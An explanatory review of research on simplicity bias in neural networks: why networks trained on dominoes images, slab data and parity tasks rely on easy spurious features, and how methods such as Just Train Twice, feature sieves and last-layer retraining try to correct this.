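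Making the random starting weights ten times larger or smaller had no effect, and neither did a different optimiser. Starting from a solution that already used the hard coordinates did help. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-slab coordinates alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and continued training on data that also had a linear coordinate. If at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate. With a smaller random share, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even with no random weights, it began to use the linear coordinate as well.

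For four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on dominoes images with λ = 1, randomizing the vehicles left each network's AUC at 1.00, while randomizing the digits reduced it to about 0.5. The vehicles alone, however, would have been enough for 95.4% accuracy.

Using only one half of the image also makes a network easier to attack. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change that would cause errors when added to any image. For DenseNet121, 99.3% of that change fell on the digit's pixels. If the network had used both halves, an attacker would probably have had to alter both.

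### Why training favours the linear coordinate

The proof uses a simpler dataset with d coordinates. The first equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second is a three-band slab: it is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y = +1. All the others are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Shah and colleagues prove that, after a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the network very probably has almost no test error. Each hidden unit then has weights of the following sizes:

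linear coordinate: about 2/√k

slab coordinate: at most about 1/(√(dk) log d), up to a constant factor

The linear weight is therefore at least roughly √d times as large as the slab weight, which stays close to its random starting value. For 10,000 coordinates, √d is 100.

A short calculation suggests why. The first coordinate times the label is always 1. The second coordinate times the label is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 equally often when y = +1, so its average is 0. At the start of training, noise largely determines which hidden units are active, so the first updates to each weight roughly follow these averages. These updates increase the linear weight and barely change the slab weight. For the same reason, an incomplete product of parity bits gives a network nothing to learn from.

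The slab weight also has little chance to catch up with the linear weights, because the linear coordinate alone can reduce the loss to almost zero. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class has a score of at least 1. About half of the k units are active for any input. With a linear weight of 2/√k and an output weight of 1/√k, each active unit contributes 2/k to the score, so together they give a score of about 1.

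The theorem applies only to data with an enormous number of coordinates, which limits its practical use. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for Shah and colleagues' paper noted that one step requires d, the number of coordinates, to exceed exp((8c/η)²), where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. With η = 1 and c = 10, this bound has 2,780 digits. The published theorem seems to include this condition indirectly, by requiring a learning rate of at least about 1/√(log d). The proof therefore offers a mechanism for the bias, but it can't be used to predict what happens with 50 coordinates. The meta-reviewer also asked whether the bias would survive with only two features, which the two-coordinate experiment answers.

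### A less accurate feature can still win

In another experiment, the easy coordinate was a worse predictor than the hard ones. Shah and colleagues combined 49 perfectly predictive seven-slab coordinates with the noisy linear coordinate described earlier, which is limited to 95% accuracy because its classes overlap. They trained networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples and kept the best of 180 combinations of settings for each size.

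Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced it to just under 50%, so the networks had still not learned to use the slabs. Without the noisy coordinate, networks of the same sizes reached 100%.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. The networks must therefore have memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slab rule, which would have classified them all correctly. This is better evidence of simplicity bias than Colored MNIST, where colour was the more accurate cue. However, Shah's team acknowledges that a search over settings doesn't rule out that some version of gradient training could find the slab rule.

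### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested this with a noisier linear coordinate that allowed only 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% because their members used the same coordinate and misclassified the same inputs. When all the coordinates were five-slabs, the networks used different coordinates, and combining ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%. An ensemble can therefore combine several equally easy features, but it doesn't lead any member to learn a harder one.

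Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered, within a size limit, to cause errors. In theory this should encourage the network to use every feature, since an attacker would then have to change more of the input. Shah's team tested it on data with ten five-slab coordinates with narrow gaps and ten seven-slab coordinates with gaps three times as wide. A classifier using only the five-slab coordinates could withstand changes of size 0.30, while one using all 20 coordinates could withstand 0.62.

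Networks with 1,000 units per layer used only the five-slabs and withstood changes of up to 0.25. At limits of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, even though the networks were large enough to represent the better classifier.

On dominoes, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from about 0% to 98–99%. According to the paper's text, the networks still ignored the vehicle, but its results table lists accuracies of about 50% under "CIFAR10-Randomized", which would mean that the networks depended entirely on the vehicle. The column is probably mislabelled and shows the results for random digits.

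### The reviewers' objection

One NeurIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper objected that anyone can construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased algorithm fails, so failure is unsurprising unless the dataset is realistic. The reviewer found dominoes more realistic than the numerical data, but not enough to support the paper's general claims. The reviewer also questioned whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10. A second reviewer thought the claim that simplicity bias "explains" problems such as spurious features was too strong.

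In their reply, the authors argued that they had modelled the slab data on known failures of real networks, such as relying on syntactic cues more than meaning. They described simplicity bias as one of several contributing factors and promised to limit their claims to the datasets they had tested. They also reported that a linear model classified the digits with 99.9% accuracy and the vehicles with 68.9%, a useful measure of the difference in difficulty between the two halves.

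The first reviewer raised the paper's score by one point after the reply, and the second lowered it by one because the overclaiming remained. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but wanted the wording changed, noting that Shah and colleagues had no evidence that the bias harms networks trained on natural images.

The published paper is only partly more cautious. It says simplicity bias *could* explain several failures and calls its broader conclusions a conjecture, but it also says poor performance under changed conditions can be "easily explained" by the bias. The reviewers were right that constructed data can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Their objection applies less to the main experimental finding, which is how completely the networks ignored features they could learn.

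### Theory for broader data

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of data. They assume that the coordinates are independent of each other given the label and that exactly one is linearly separable. There can be any number of other coordinates, at least one of which must also determine the label. If training converges in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and some technical conditions hold, the network's output depends only on the linearly separable coordinate.

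The theorem is less general than it sounds because it assumes the classes are at least 2 apart on the linear coordinate, while they are at most 1 apart on any other. In every case it covers, the simplest coordinate also has the widest gap, which could be part of the reason the network prefers it.

Morwani and colleagues measured simplicity by how few directions in a network's input affect its answer. They trained a small network on the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. On dominoes, a single direction in this 2,048-dimensional space almost determined the small network's answer. When they combined this direction from one image with everything else from another, the small network predicted the first image's label 94.2% of the time. The direction could mix information from the digit and the vehicle, so this doesn't show which half the network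 used.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the requirement that any feature be linearly separable. They study two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first the hidden units barely affect one another, and each one's growth depends on how well its output matches the labels:

G(v) = ½ × average of y · φ(v, x)

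Here v is the unit's weight vector, and φ(v, x) is its output for input x, using a slightly smoothed ReLU. Units whose directions give the largest positive or negative values of G grow fastest. Their growth is exponential, so they soon dominate the network. The number of directions they occupy doesn't depend on the network's width.

For data with an XOR pattern (a two-bit parity rotated by 45 degrees), Tsoy and Konstantinov show that a wide network ends up using only four directions. The last stage of the proof relies on an assumption about a four-unit network, which they support with simulations. Solving XOR requires these directions, so the network isn't leaving a harder alternative unused. "Simplicity" in this theorem means using few distinct features, whereas in Shah's experiments it means using the easier of two sufficient features.

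They tested the second meaning on ten-class dominoes, where each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. They trained a ResNet-18, then fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features using dominoes whose digits and photographs were unrelated. This classifier recognised the digits with about 99% accuracy but the photographs with at most about 45%, compared with about 90% for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs alone. Guessing would give 10%, so the features still contained some information about the photographs, but much less than the network could have learned.

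Further training made this information harder to use. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy on the photographs fell by about eight percentage points when the new classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that training makes the simple features so large that the harder ones are difficult to read, rather than erasing them directly.

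### When the digit only narrows the choice

In the original dominoes, the digit is enough to classify every training image. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested a case where the digit only narrows down the label. The labels were four classes of photograph, but there were only two digit classes. The digit 1 appeared with automobiles and cats, and the other digit appeared with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore ruled out two of the four labels, and the network had to use the photograph to decide between the other two.

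Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. For images with a 1, it answered "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time. It classified 99.0% of the dogs with a 1 as cats, because "dog" had never appeared with that digit. Overall accuracy was about 49%, but the network distinguished vehicles from animals correctly in 96.8% of images.

Du compares this to a decision tree that uses the digit first and the photograph second. The photographs alone would have determined all four labels, but the network would have had to distinguish automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs. With the digit, it only has to distinguish vehicles from animals, which is easier.

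The result also depends on which factor defines the label. The table below shows average accuracy across labels when the two factors no longer correlate. The patches are black squares with one white corner.

| What determines the label | Correlated factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Digit | 49.4% |
| Digit | Photograph | 99.2% |
| Digit | Patch | 50.0% |
| Patch | Digit | 100.0% |

The spurious factor did harm only when it was easier to learn than the core factor. Digits were easier than photographs but harder than patches, so a factor's difficulty matters only relative to the alternatives.

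Networks in Du's experiment learned something from the harder factor, unlike those in Shah's experiment with the 95% accurate coordinate. A likely reason is that the easy factor left more examples ambiguous in Du's data. The digit never determines the label there, so memorising the ambiguous examples would mean memorising the whole training set. Only 10% of the examples in Shah's data were ambiguous, few enough for a network to memorise many of them.

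### Simplicity or availability

These results fit the idea that networks prefer simple features, but other properties may matter too. A NeurIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper pointed to Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two features both predict the label, a network's preference reflects "what was most linearly decodable from the untrained model". This suggests comparing a cue's *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input) with its *predictivity* (how often it matches the label). Simple cues tend to be highly available, but large size or high contrast can also make a cue available.

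The model with two informative numbers from the first section shows that availability can matter when two signals are equally simple. A single threshold is enough to use either number. In the condition β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c, the strengths β_s and β_c correspond to availability, and 2λ − 1 to predictivity. A classifier can therefore rely more on a strong enough spurious signal than on the core signal, even though the spurious signal is no simpler and predicts the label less accurately.

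In Dominoes, it is hard to tell whether a network prefers the digits because they are simple or because their signal is more available, since the digits are both simple and high in contrast. An experimenter could divide the digits' pixel values by ten, which would weaken the signal without making the classification rule more complicated. If the network then switched to the vehicle, availability would explain its original preference for the digits better than simplicity.

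The slab data provide some evidence that signal strength doesn't fully explain which factor a network uses. The gaps were equally wide in the main experiments, and in the adversarial-training experiment the networks used the five-slabs even though the seven-slabs had gaps three times as wide. But availability depends on more than gap width. A random hidden layer may also make a five-slab easier to read than a seven-slab, and simplicity and availability would then predict the same choice.

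### Making a network use the harder half

When λ = 1, giving more weight to the minority groups can't help, because those groups are empty. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, instead try to remove easy features while the network is training. They assume that these features appear in the early layers, spread through the later ones and prevent the network from learning harder features. Their method alternates between two steps:

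1. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the features in an early or middle layer. This step doesn't change the main network's features, so the auxiliary network can use only what is already there.
2. The auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers before it change to make its predictions uninformative. With two classes, the target is a probability of 50% for each.

If an early layer represents the digit clearly, the auxiliary network will learn to use it, and the second step will suppress it. Learning the vehicle then helps the main network reduce its loss. On dominoes with λ = 1, Tiwari and Shenoy found that the sieve made the digit harder to decode and the vehicle easier to decode in the later layers. As with any decoding test, this doesn't prove that the network's answers depend on the vehicle.

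Another approach is to train several models that use different features. Morwani and colleagues propose OrthoP, which finds the few input directions that most affect a first model, removes them from the data and trains a second model on what remains. On dominoes, the scores of two ordinary models within each class had a correlation of 0.998, compared with 0.787 for the first model and an OrthoP model. The models' mistakes also overlapped less, by 5.6% on average. The standard deviation was 7.9%, which is large but as expected, since the first model misclassified only about 0.3% of images and there were few mistakes to compare.

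The second model was clearly different from the first, but these figures don't establish that it used the vehicle. Morwani and colleagues report that, on real-world datasets, combining an OrthoP pair can resist random noise better than combining two ordinary models. Resistance to noise is useful, but it is different from classifying a car correctly when it appears with a 1.

Other methods encourage models to disagree during training, and Morwani and colleagues describe two. Teney and colleagues train models whose input gradients point in different directions. An input gradient measures how much each pixel affects a model's score, so the second model has to respond to different pixels from the first. Lee, Yao and Finn require models to differ on unlabelled data from the target setting, which helps if some of the images have conflicting halves. For a car with a 1, one model can predict "car"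 and the other "truck", and the method can reward this difference without using the correct label.

### Choosing the right model

Even if one of these methods produces one model that uses the digit and another that uses the vehicle, the training data doesn't show which is right, because at λ = 1 both rules fit every label. The digit model, which uses the shortcut, would score higher on ordinary validation data, with nearly 100% compared to perhaps 95.4% for the vehicle model.

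The feature sieve has the same problem. Tiwari and Shenoy point out that a simple feature may be the best predictor, so suppressing it is sometimes a mistake. They therefore choose the sieve's position, strength and timing by validation error and include standard training among the options. But if the validation images also have λ = 1, validation error gives no basis for preferring a network that uses the vehicle.

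A few images with conflicting halves, labeled by someone who knows the task, would be enough to choose between the digit model and the vehicle model. Suppose the digit model always reads the digit correctly and the vehicle model is right 95.4% of the time. The digit model is wrong on every conflicting image, so the vehicle model can be identified once it classifies one correctly. The probability of this is 95.4% with one image and about 99.8% with two independent images.

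## How core and spurious factors are learned over time

Shah and colleagues tested their dominoes networks after training on data in which the digit and the vehicle always agreed. Qiu and colleagues measured both factors throughout training. They set λ below 1, so their data always included some examples that contradicted the shortcut. When trained on a steady supply of new Boolean examples, their networks learned the core factor, but later than they would have without the spurious factor, and they usually kept the spurious factor in their features.

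### One training run

The clearest case has a spurious parity of degree four, a core parity of degree ten and λ = 0.9. The network has two layers and 100 hidden units. It trains on batches of 64 newly drawn strings, with about 156 updates per epoch. The run has three stages:

1. The network guesses, and its core and spurious correlations are both close to 0.
2. The spurious correlation jumps to nearly 1 while the core correlation stays near 0. The network now answers with the spurious parity, so it is right on about 90% of training examples.
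3. The core correlation rises towards 1 and the spurious correlation falls.

The spurious correlation has to fall as the core correlation approaches 1, so its fall in stage 3 doesn't show that the network has forgotten the spurious parity. The decoded spurious correlation stays high until the end of the run.

### Why the lower degree comes first

The first update on parity data can favour some bits even though no single bit correlates with the label, because the gradient depends on which hidden units are active. A ReLU unit with all its weights at +1 is active when most of the bits are +1, so its activation depends on a majority vote over the whole string. A majority vote correlates slightly with products of several bits, and these correlations appear in the gradient.

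Let ξ_k be the correlation between the majority vote over n bits and the product of k of them (its Fourier coefficient of order k). The update to the weight on bit x_j depends on the average of the label times x_j over the strings that activate the unit. The label is the product of c core bits. If x_j is one of them, multiplying by x_j cancels that bit and leaves a product of c − 1 bits. If x_j is irrelevant, the product grows to c + 1 bits. The same reasoning applies to the s spurious bits, except that the spurious parity has a correlation of only 2λ − 1 with the label. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting difference between relevant and irrelevant bits the "Fourier gap". Leaving out the sign, it is:

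core bits: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

spurious bits: (λ − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

For long strings, the size of ξ_k is roughly n^(−(k−1)/2), so adding two bits to a parity makes its gap about n times smaller. This approximation fails on strings of about 20 bits, because a degree of ten isn't small compared with the length of the string. With 21 bits (the formula requires an odd number) and λ = 0.9, the exact coefficients give a gap of about 0.0044 for the spurious bits and 0.00027 for the core bits. The spurious gap is 16 times larger, which clearly favours the spurious parity, though the approximation would put the ratio in the thousands.

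### The plateau and the slowdown

Once the network has found the spurious parity, it can lower its loss further only by adjusting its confidence. The sigmoid function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the network's score z into a probability that the label is +1. The spurious parity matches the label in a fraction λ of examples, so the best probability for a model that sees only the spurious bits is also λ. Solving φ(z) = λ gives the best score:

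h_s(x) = log(λ/(1 − λ)) · f_s(x)

At λ = 0.9, the score is +2.20 or −2.20. A score of larger magnitude would reduce the total loss on majority examples but increase the total loss on minority examples by more.

The contribution of each example to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. At λ = 0.9 that probability is 0.1 for a majority example and 0.9 for a minority one. The majority makes up 90% of the data and the minority 10%, so each group contributes 0.09. The groups now have equal weight, as in balanced data, which leaves no reason to strengthen the spurious parity any further. But the total weight is only 0.18. In a network that has learned nothing, every example contributes 0.5. The gradient for the core weights is therefore 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 times its normal size. For any λ, the factor is:

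2λ(1 − λ) / ½ = 4λ(1 − λ)

The last column below shows how much longer the core factor would take if the speed of learning were proportional to the gradient.

| λ | Best score from spurious bits | Core gradient factor | Relative learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 |

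These times are rough, because the factor holds only while the core part of the network outputs values near 0. Qiu and colleagues note that the slowdown weakens later. According to their loss formula, the factor rises towards its square root as the network becomes confident in the core parity. At λ = 0.9, it would rise from 0.36 to 0.60.

### What the theory proves

Qiu and colleagues prove results about separate moments of training and assume that the network reaches each one:

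| Step | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The first update favours the lower degree | Exact formula for the gradient | Every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 |
| The network learns the spurious parity | Theorem | A modified training procedure, and a much higher core degree |
| The score settles at log(λ/(1 − λ)) | Theorem about the best possible score | Training reaches that score using only the spurious bits |
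| The core gradient shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) | Exact calculation | The rest of the network has an output near 0 |
| The spurious factor persists | Calculation for an idealised network | Separate parts of the network compute the two parities |

The modified procedure in the second row makes one large update to the hidden layer, sets the weights with below-average gradients to zero, and then trains only the output layer. The experiments used ordinary training from small random weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

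LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a theorem about training from start to finish, with ordinary updates to both layers. Their problem is smaller, with XOR as the core factor and a single spurious bit. If the minority share, 1 − λ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of bits d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with enough examples to learn XOR if there were no spurious bit.

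In the first phase of the proof, the weights on both factors grow exponentially at similar rates, but the spurious weight starts out larger by a factor of about √d. In the second phase, the network already classifies majority examples with high confidence, so these examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient and the core weights nearly stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar say their theorem proves Qiu's finding that easier spurious factors slow core learning more. The theorem shows that one very easy factor can block learning of a harder one, but it doesn't compare spurious factors of different difficulty.

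For minority shares that don't shrink, they rely on simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden units. When the minority was large enough, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. They also analyse a simplified single unit, whose output from the spurious bit settles at log(λ/(1 − λ)), as in Qiu's theory. Its core weight then grows at this rate:

2λ(1 − λ) log(λ/(1 − λ))

The rate falls from 0.40 at λ = 0.9 to 0.09 at λ = 0.99, which fits the slowdown. However, it is only 0.19 at λ = 0.6, so the formula also predicts slower core learning under a weak correlation than under a fairly strong one. Qiu's experiments show no such effect. The formula probably predicts it because the simplified unit ties its output weight to its spurious weight, which is small when the correlation is weak.

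### Effects of degree and correlation strength

In Qiu's experiments, lower-degree spurious parities delayed learning of the core parity more, but even a spurious parity almost as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay.

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) doesn't depend on the spurious degree, so the degree matters mainly because it affects when the slowdown begins. Suppose the core parity would take 100 epochs alone, progress is proportional to the gradient, and λ = 0.9. If the network learns the spurious parity after 10 epochs, the remaining 90 epochs of progress take 90/0.36 = 250 epochs, for a total of 260. If it learns the spurious parity after 60 epochs, the total is about 171. Real progress on a parity is much less steady, but the example shows why a spurious factor learned late still slows learning of the core parity somewhat.

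The correlation strength made little difference up to about λ = 0.8, after which the number of epochs needed to learn the core parity rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only above a certain λ. The other is that a strong correlation makes it harder to learn the core factor, or to unlearn the spurious one, later in training. For degrees four and ten, the Fourier gap formula puts that λ at about 0.52, so the initial gradients can't explain a rise at 0.8. The second explanation fits better. In the table above, relative learning time increases by about 0.5 between λ = 0.6 and 0.8, then by 1.2 between 0.8 and 0.9, and a smooth curve of this shape would look much like a threshold.

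Deeper fully connected networks behaved the same way, but transformers may not. Paren's transformers struggled with long parities and handled noisy parity features better than fully connected networks did. At λ = 0.9, the spurious parity is simple, with 10% noise, and the core parity is complex and noiseless. A transformer might therefore stay on the plateau longer.

### Separate units for each factor

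Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights of individual hidden units. Some units gained large weights on the four spurious bits during the early jump and kept them. Other units developed large weights on the ten core bits later. In a four-layer network trained on staircase functions, core and spurious units each took their input mainly from units of the same type in the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar division in their simulations.

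Qiu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If a unit's core weights are too small to affect whether it is active, and the rest of the network already computes the core parity equally well on every string, the gradient on those core weights is zero, so the unit can't change roles. They state the condition on the weights as the core weights adding up to less than each spurious weight, but this isn't quite enough. For example, four equal spurious weights cancel when two of the spurious bits are +1 and two are −1, and the core bits then determine whether the unit is active.

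For image networks, they fitted a new last layer to each factor in turn and counted the features with large weights. The final column below is calculated assuming that the two resulting sets of features are independent random choices from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Core units | Spurious units | Units in both sets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
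| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The small overlaps are about what chance would produce, so they don't show that training keeps the factors apart, although Qiu and colleagues take them as evidence of separate subnetworks. The overlaps do suggest that a classifier needs few shared units. Removing those units from the dominoes network hardly changed the decoded core correlation and left the decoded spurious correlation at 1. The Boolean networks give stronger evidence of a real division because their input weights show directly which bits each unit uses.

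### What the network keeps

At high λ, the spurious factor remained in the features and the last layer even after long training, and a penalty on large weights didn't remove it. In one parity network, the last-layer weights averaged 0.97 for spurious units and 1.53 for core units. Near λ = 0.6, both the decoded spurious correlation and the spurious weights declined as the network learned the core parity.

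The idealised network explains much of this difference. Suppose one part of it outputs γ_c · f_c(x) and another γ_s · f_s(x), where γ_c and γ_s are positive numbers that measure confidence. The score for the correct label is γ_c + γ_s on majority examples and γ_c − γ_s on minority ones, so the average loss is:

−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

If γ_c is larger than γ_s, every answer is correct. A positive γ_s still reduces the average loss, because the majority is larger than the minority.

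Qiu and colleagues say that the best γ_s falls to 0 as γ_c grows without limit, and they explain persistence by the fact that real training stops before then. Their own formula gives a different limit. When γ_c is large, −log φ(z) is close to e^(−z), and the loss is approximately:

e^(−γ_c) × [λe^(−γ_s) + (1 − λ)e^(γ_s)]

The bracket is smallest when γ_s = ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), regardless of γ_c. This is half the score on the plateau, or 1.10 at λ = 0.9 and 0.20 at λ = 0.6. The case for persistence is therefore stronger than the paper claims, although the benefit of keeping the spurious output becomes tiny as the loss approaches zero.

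How much of the spurious correlation persists also depends on the training method. On Qiu's staircase data, *The Rich and the Simple* found lower decoded spurious correlations with the optimiser Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent.

### When both factors develop together

The network learns staircase functions without the clear stages seen in the parity run. With a spurious staircase of degree 7, a core staircase of degree 14 and λ = 0.9, it learned both at the same time, starting with their short products.

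The reason is that the first bit of either staircase is initially almost equally useful for predicting the label. Each product in the core staircase has a correlation of 0.21 with the label. Each product in the spurious staircase has a correlation of 0.31 with the spurious factor, and so 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25 with the label. With a spurious staircase of degree ten, the spurious products' correlation with the label drops to about 0.20, slightly below that of the core products, so the initial correlations don't favor learning the spurious factor alone first.

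The harder dominoes set, which joins cats or dogs to vehicles, gave similar results. Both halves are colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and are harder to learn than digits. With vehicles as the core factor, Qiu and colleagues also compared three spurious factors at λ = 0.95: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and dresses and coats. The harder spurious factors lowered the final core correlation less.

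Pretraining can hide these dynamics. Networks that started from ImageNet weights kept a low spurious correlation throughout training on dominoes. Such networks often have a high decoded core correlation from the start, so a training run may show little of how they learn the core factor.

### Guessing the minority group from an early model

Several correction methods depend on the network learning the spurious factor first. They have no group labels for the training data, so they use the behaviour of an early model to guess which examples belong to the minority. *Just Train Twice* (2021) is the best known. As *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises it, the method has two stages:

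1. Train a standard model briefly and record the examples it misclassifies.
2. Train again with extra weight on those examples.

If the early model uses only the digit, it misclassifies exactly 500 of the 10,000 car and truck images at λ = 0.95, namely the minority images. Counting each of these 19 times gives 9,500, the size of the majority, so the second model trains on effectively balanced data.

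Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) propose SPARE in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. The method separates the groups by the model's outputs early in training, then samples the smaller groups more often. They prove that the groups can be separated this early and report worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than earlier methods. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, the proof uses a linearised network and a squared loss.

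Now suppose that the early model has begun to learn both factors and is right on 90% of majority images and 40% of minority ones. It misclassifies 950 majority images and 300 minority images, so more than three quarters of the images with extra weight come from the wrong group. Qiu and colleagues measure such guesses with the *Jaccard score*, where A is the set of examples the method selects and B is the true minority:

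|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A perfect guess scores 1. Here A has 1,250 images, B has 500 and they share 300, so the score is 300/1,450, or about 0.21.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proves that minority examples are over-represented among early errors if the early model has a simplicity bias, with an error rate of ε on the majority and 1 − ε on the minority. At λ = 0.95, minority examples make up all the errors if ε = 0 and half of them if ε = 5%, which is still heavy over-representation. Qiu's objection is to the assumption itself, because a network that learns both factors together needn't have such a high error rate on the minority.

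*Just Train Twice* and SPARE found the minority on parity data with an easy spurious factor. Neither reached a Jaccard score of 0.5 at any epoch on the harder dominoes set or the harder staircase set, which had degrees of 10 and 14 and 60,000 strings. Qiu and colleagues then retrained with the best guess from any epoch, but worst-group accuracy did not improve. It was 53% on the dominoes and 42% on the staircases.

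The debiasing methods tested also lowered the core correlation. On the staircases, it fell from 0.56 after standard training to between −0.31 and 0.28 after debiasing. On the dominoes, it fell from 0.375 to between −0.22 and 0.15. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing on balanced data. One likely cause is that the early model had partly learned the core factor, so its errors were the examples on which that partial knowledge gave the wrong answer. Giving those errors extra weight would then teach the second model to reverse some of what the first had learned correctly.

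*Just Train Twice* is also hard to time. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that it must wait at least until the spurious factor dominates, since earlier errors may have little to do with the groups. If it waits too long, the model starts to classify minority examples correctly. With staircases, there may be no suitable moment in between. Qiu and colleagues also tested methods that rank examples by their loss or by disagreement between models. Minority examples tended to rank high, but without group labels it was hard to know how many to select.

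Qiu and colleagues argue that these methods look better than they are because the spurious factors in common benchmarks are very easy to learn. Later evidence from Waterbirds is consistent with this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tracked a network's scores for images of landbirds on land and found that the part due to the background settled much faster than the part due to the bird.

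Another approach is to look for minority examples after training. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that networks fit minority training examples with the help of a small set of neurons. Disrupting those neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the minority but hardly affected the majority. If a network has memorised its minority examples, its answers on them may also be easier to change by altering the input.

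*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses such a signal, so it doesn't need the model to learn the spurious factor first. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two percentage points. This result comes from a single training run, on a dataset where early detection already works. The method selected about twice as many examples as there were in the minority, which limits its Jaccard score to about 0.5. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a selection is useless, since giving extra weight to some majority examples does little harm if most of the minority is also selected. Qiu's finding that retraining failed to help is stronger evidence than a low score.

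## Transfer and last-layer retraining

Correction methods that guess the minority group have to train a second network. Last-layer retraining keeps the biased network's features and replaces only the final linear layer. It can work if the network has learned the core factor but gives it too little weight in its predictions. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption has no theoretical justification yet, so the evidence for it is experimental.

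### Refitting on balanced data

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* calls its method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze all the other weights.
3. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression, using a small set in which every group has the same number of examples.

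The third step resembles the measurement of decoded correlation, but the new classifier becomes part of the model. The balanced set can be very small. In Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so four equal groups contain 532. With 2,048 features per image, many different classifiers would fit the set perfectly. The method therefore uses a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and averages the weights from ten fits on random balanced subsets.

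The paper tested this on its three dominoes sets, whose core halves show sevens and nines, clothing, or vehicles. At λ = 1, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0% on all three sets. Refitting raised it to a high level on the digit and clothing sets but not on the vehicle set. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, the refitted classifiers came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three sets.

The paper's five-class Colored MNIST results show the effect of the agreement rate in more detail. A network trained on data with no spurious correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

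| Agreement between colour and class | Worst group before refitting | Worst group after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95% agreement, refitting recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. At 99.5%, the training set contains about 270 counterexamples, but accuracy after refitting is only three points higher than with no counterexamples.

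The balanced set works best when it consists of images that the network has not trained on. On CelebA, refitting on held-out images gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 80.7% for refitting on training images. Removing the minority group from the network's training data and using those images only for refitting gave 89.0%. A likely explanation is that the network memorises the minority images it trains on. Their features may then not resemble those of new minority images, so a classifier fitted to them learns the wrong rule.

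### Learning or transfer

High accuracy after refitting doesn't prove that the network learned the core factor. Filters that detect the curve of a 0 or the stroke of a 1 also respond to the outline of a coat, so a network trained only on digits may have features that happen to be useful for classifying clothing.

The transfer control described earlier, which refits a network trained only on the digits, tests for this. Any accuracy this network reaches must come from features it learned for the digits or from properties it had before training. The table compares it with the networks trained on whole images.

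| Core half | Transfer from digits alone | Refitted at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 | Refitted at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens and nines | 92.5% | Above transfer | 99% |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% | Above transfer | About the same as transfer |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% | Above transfer | About the same as transfer |

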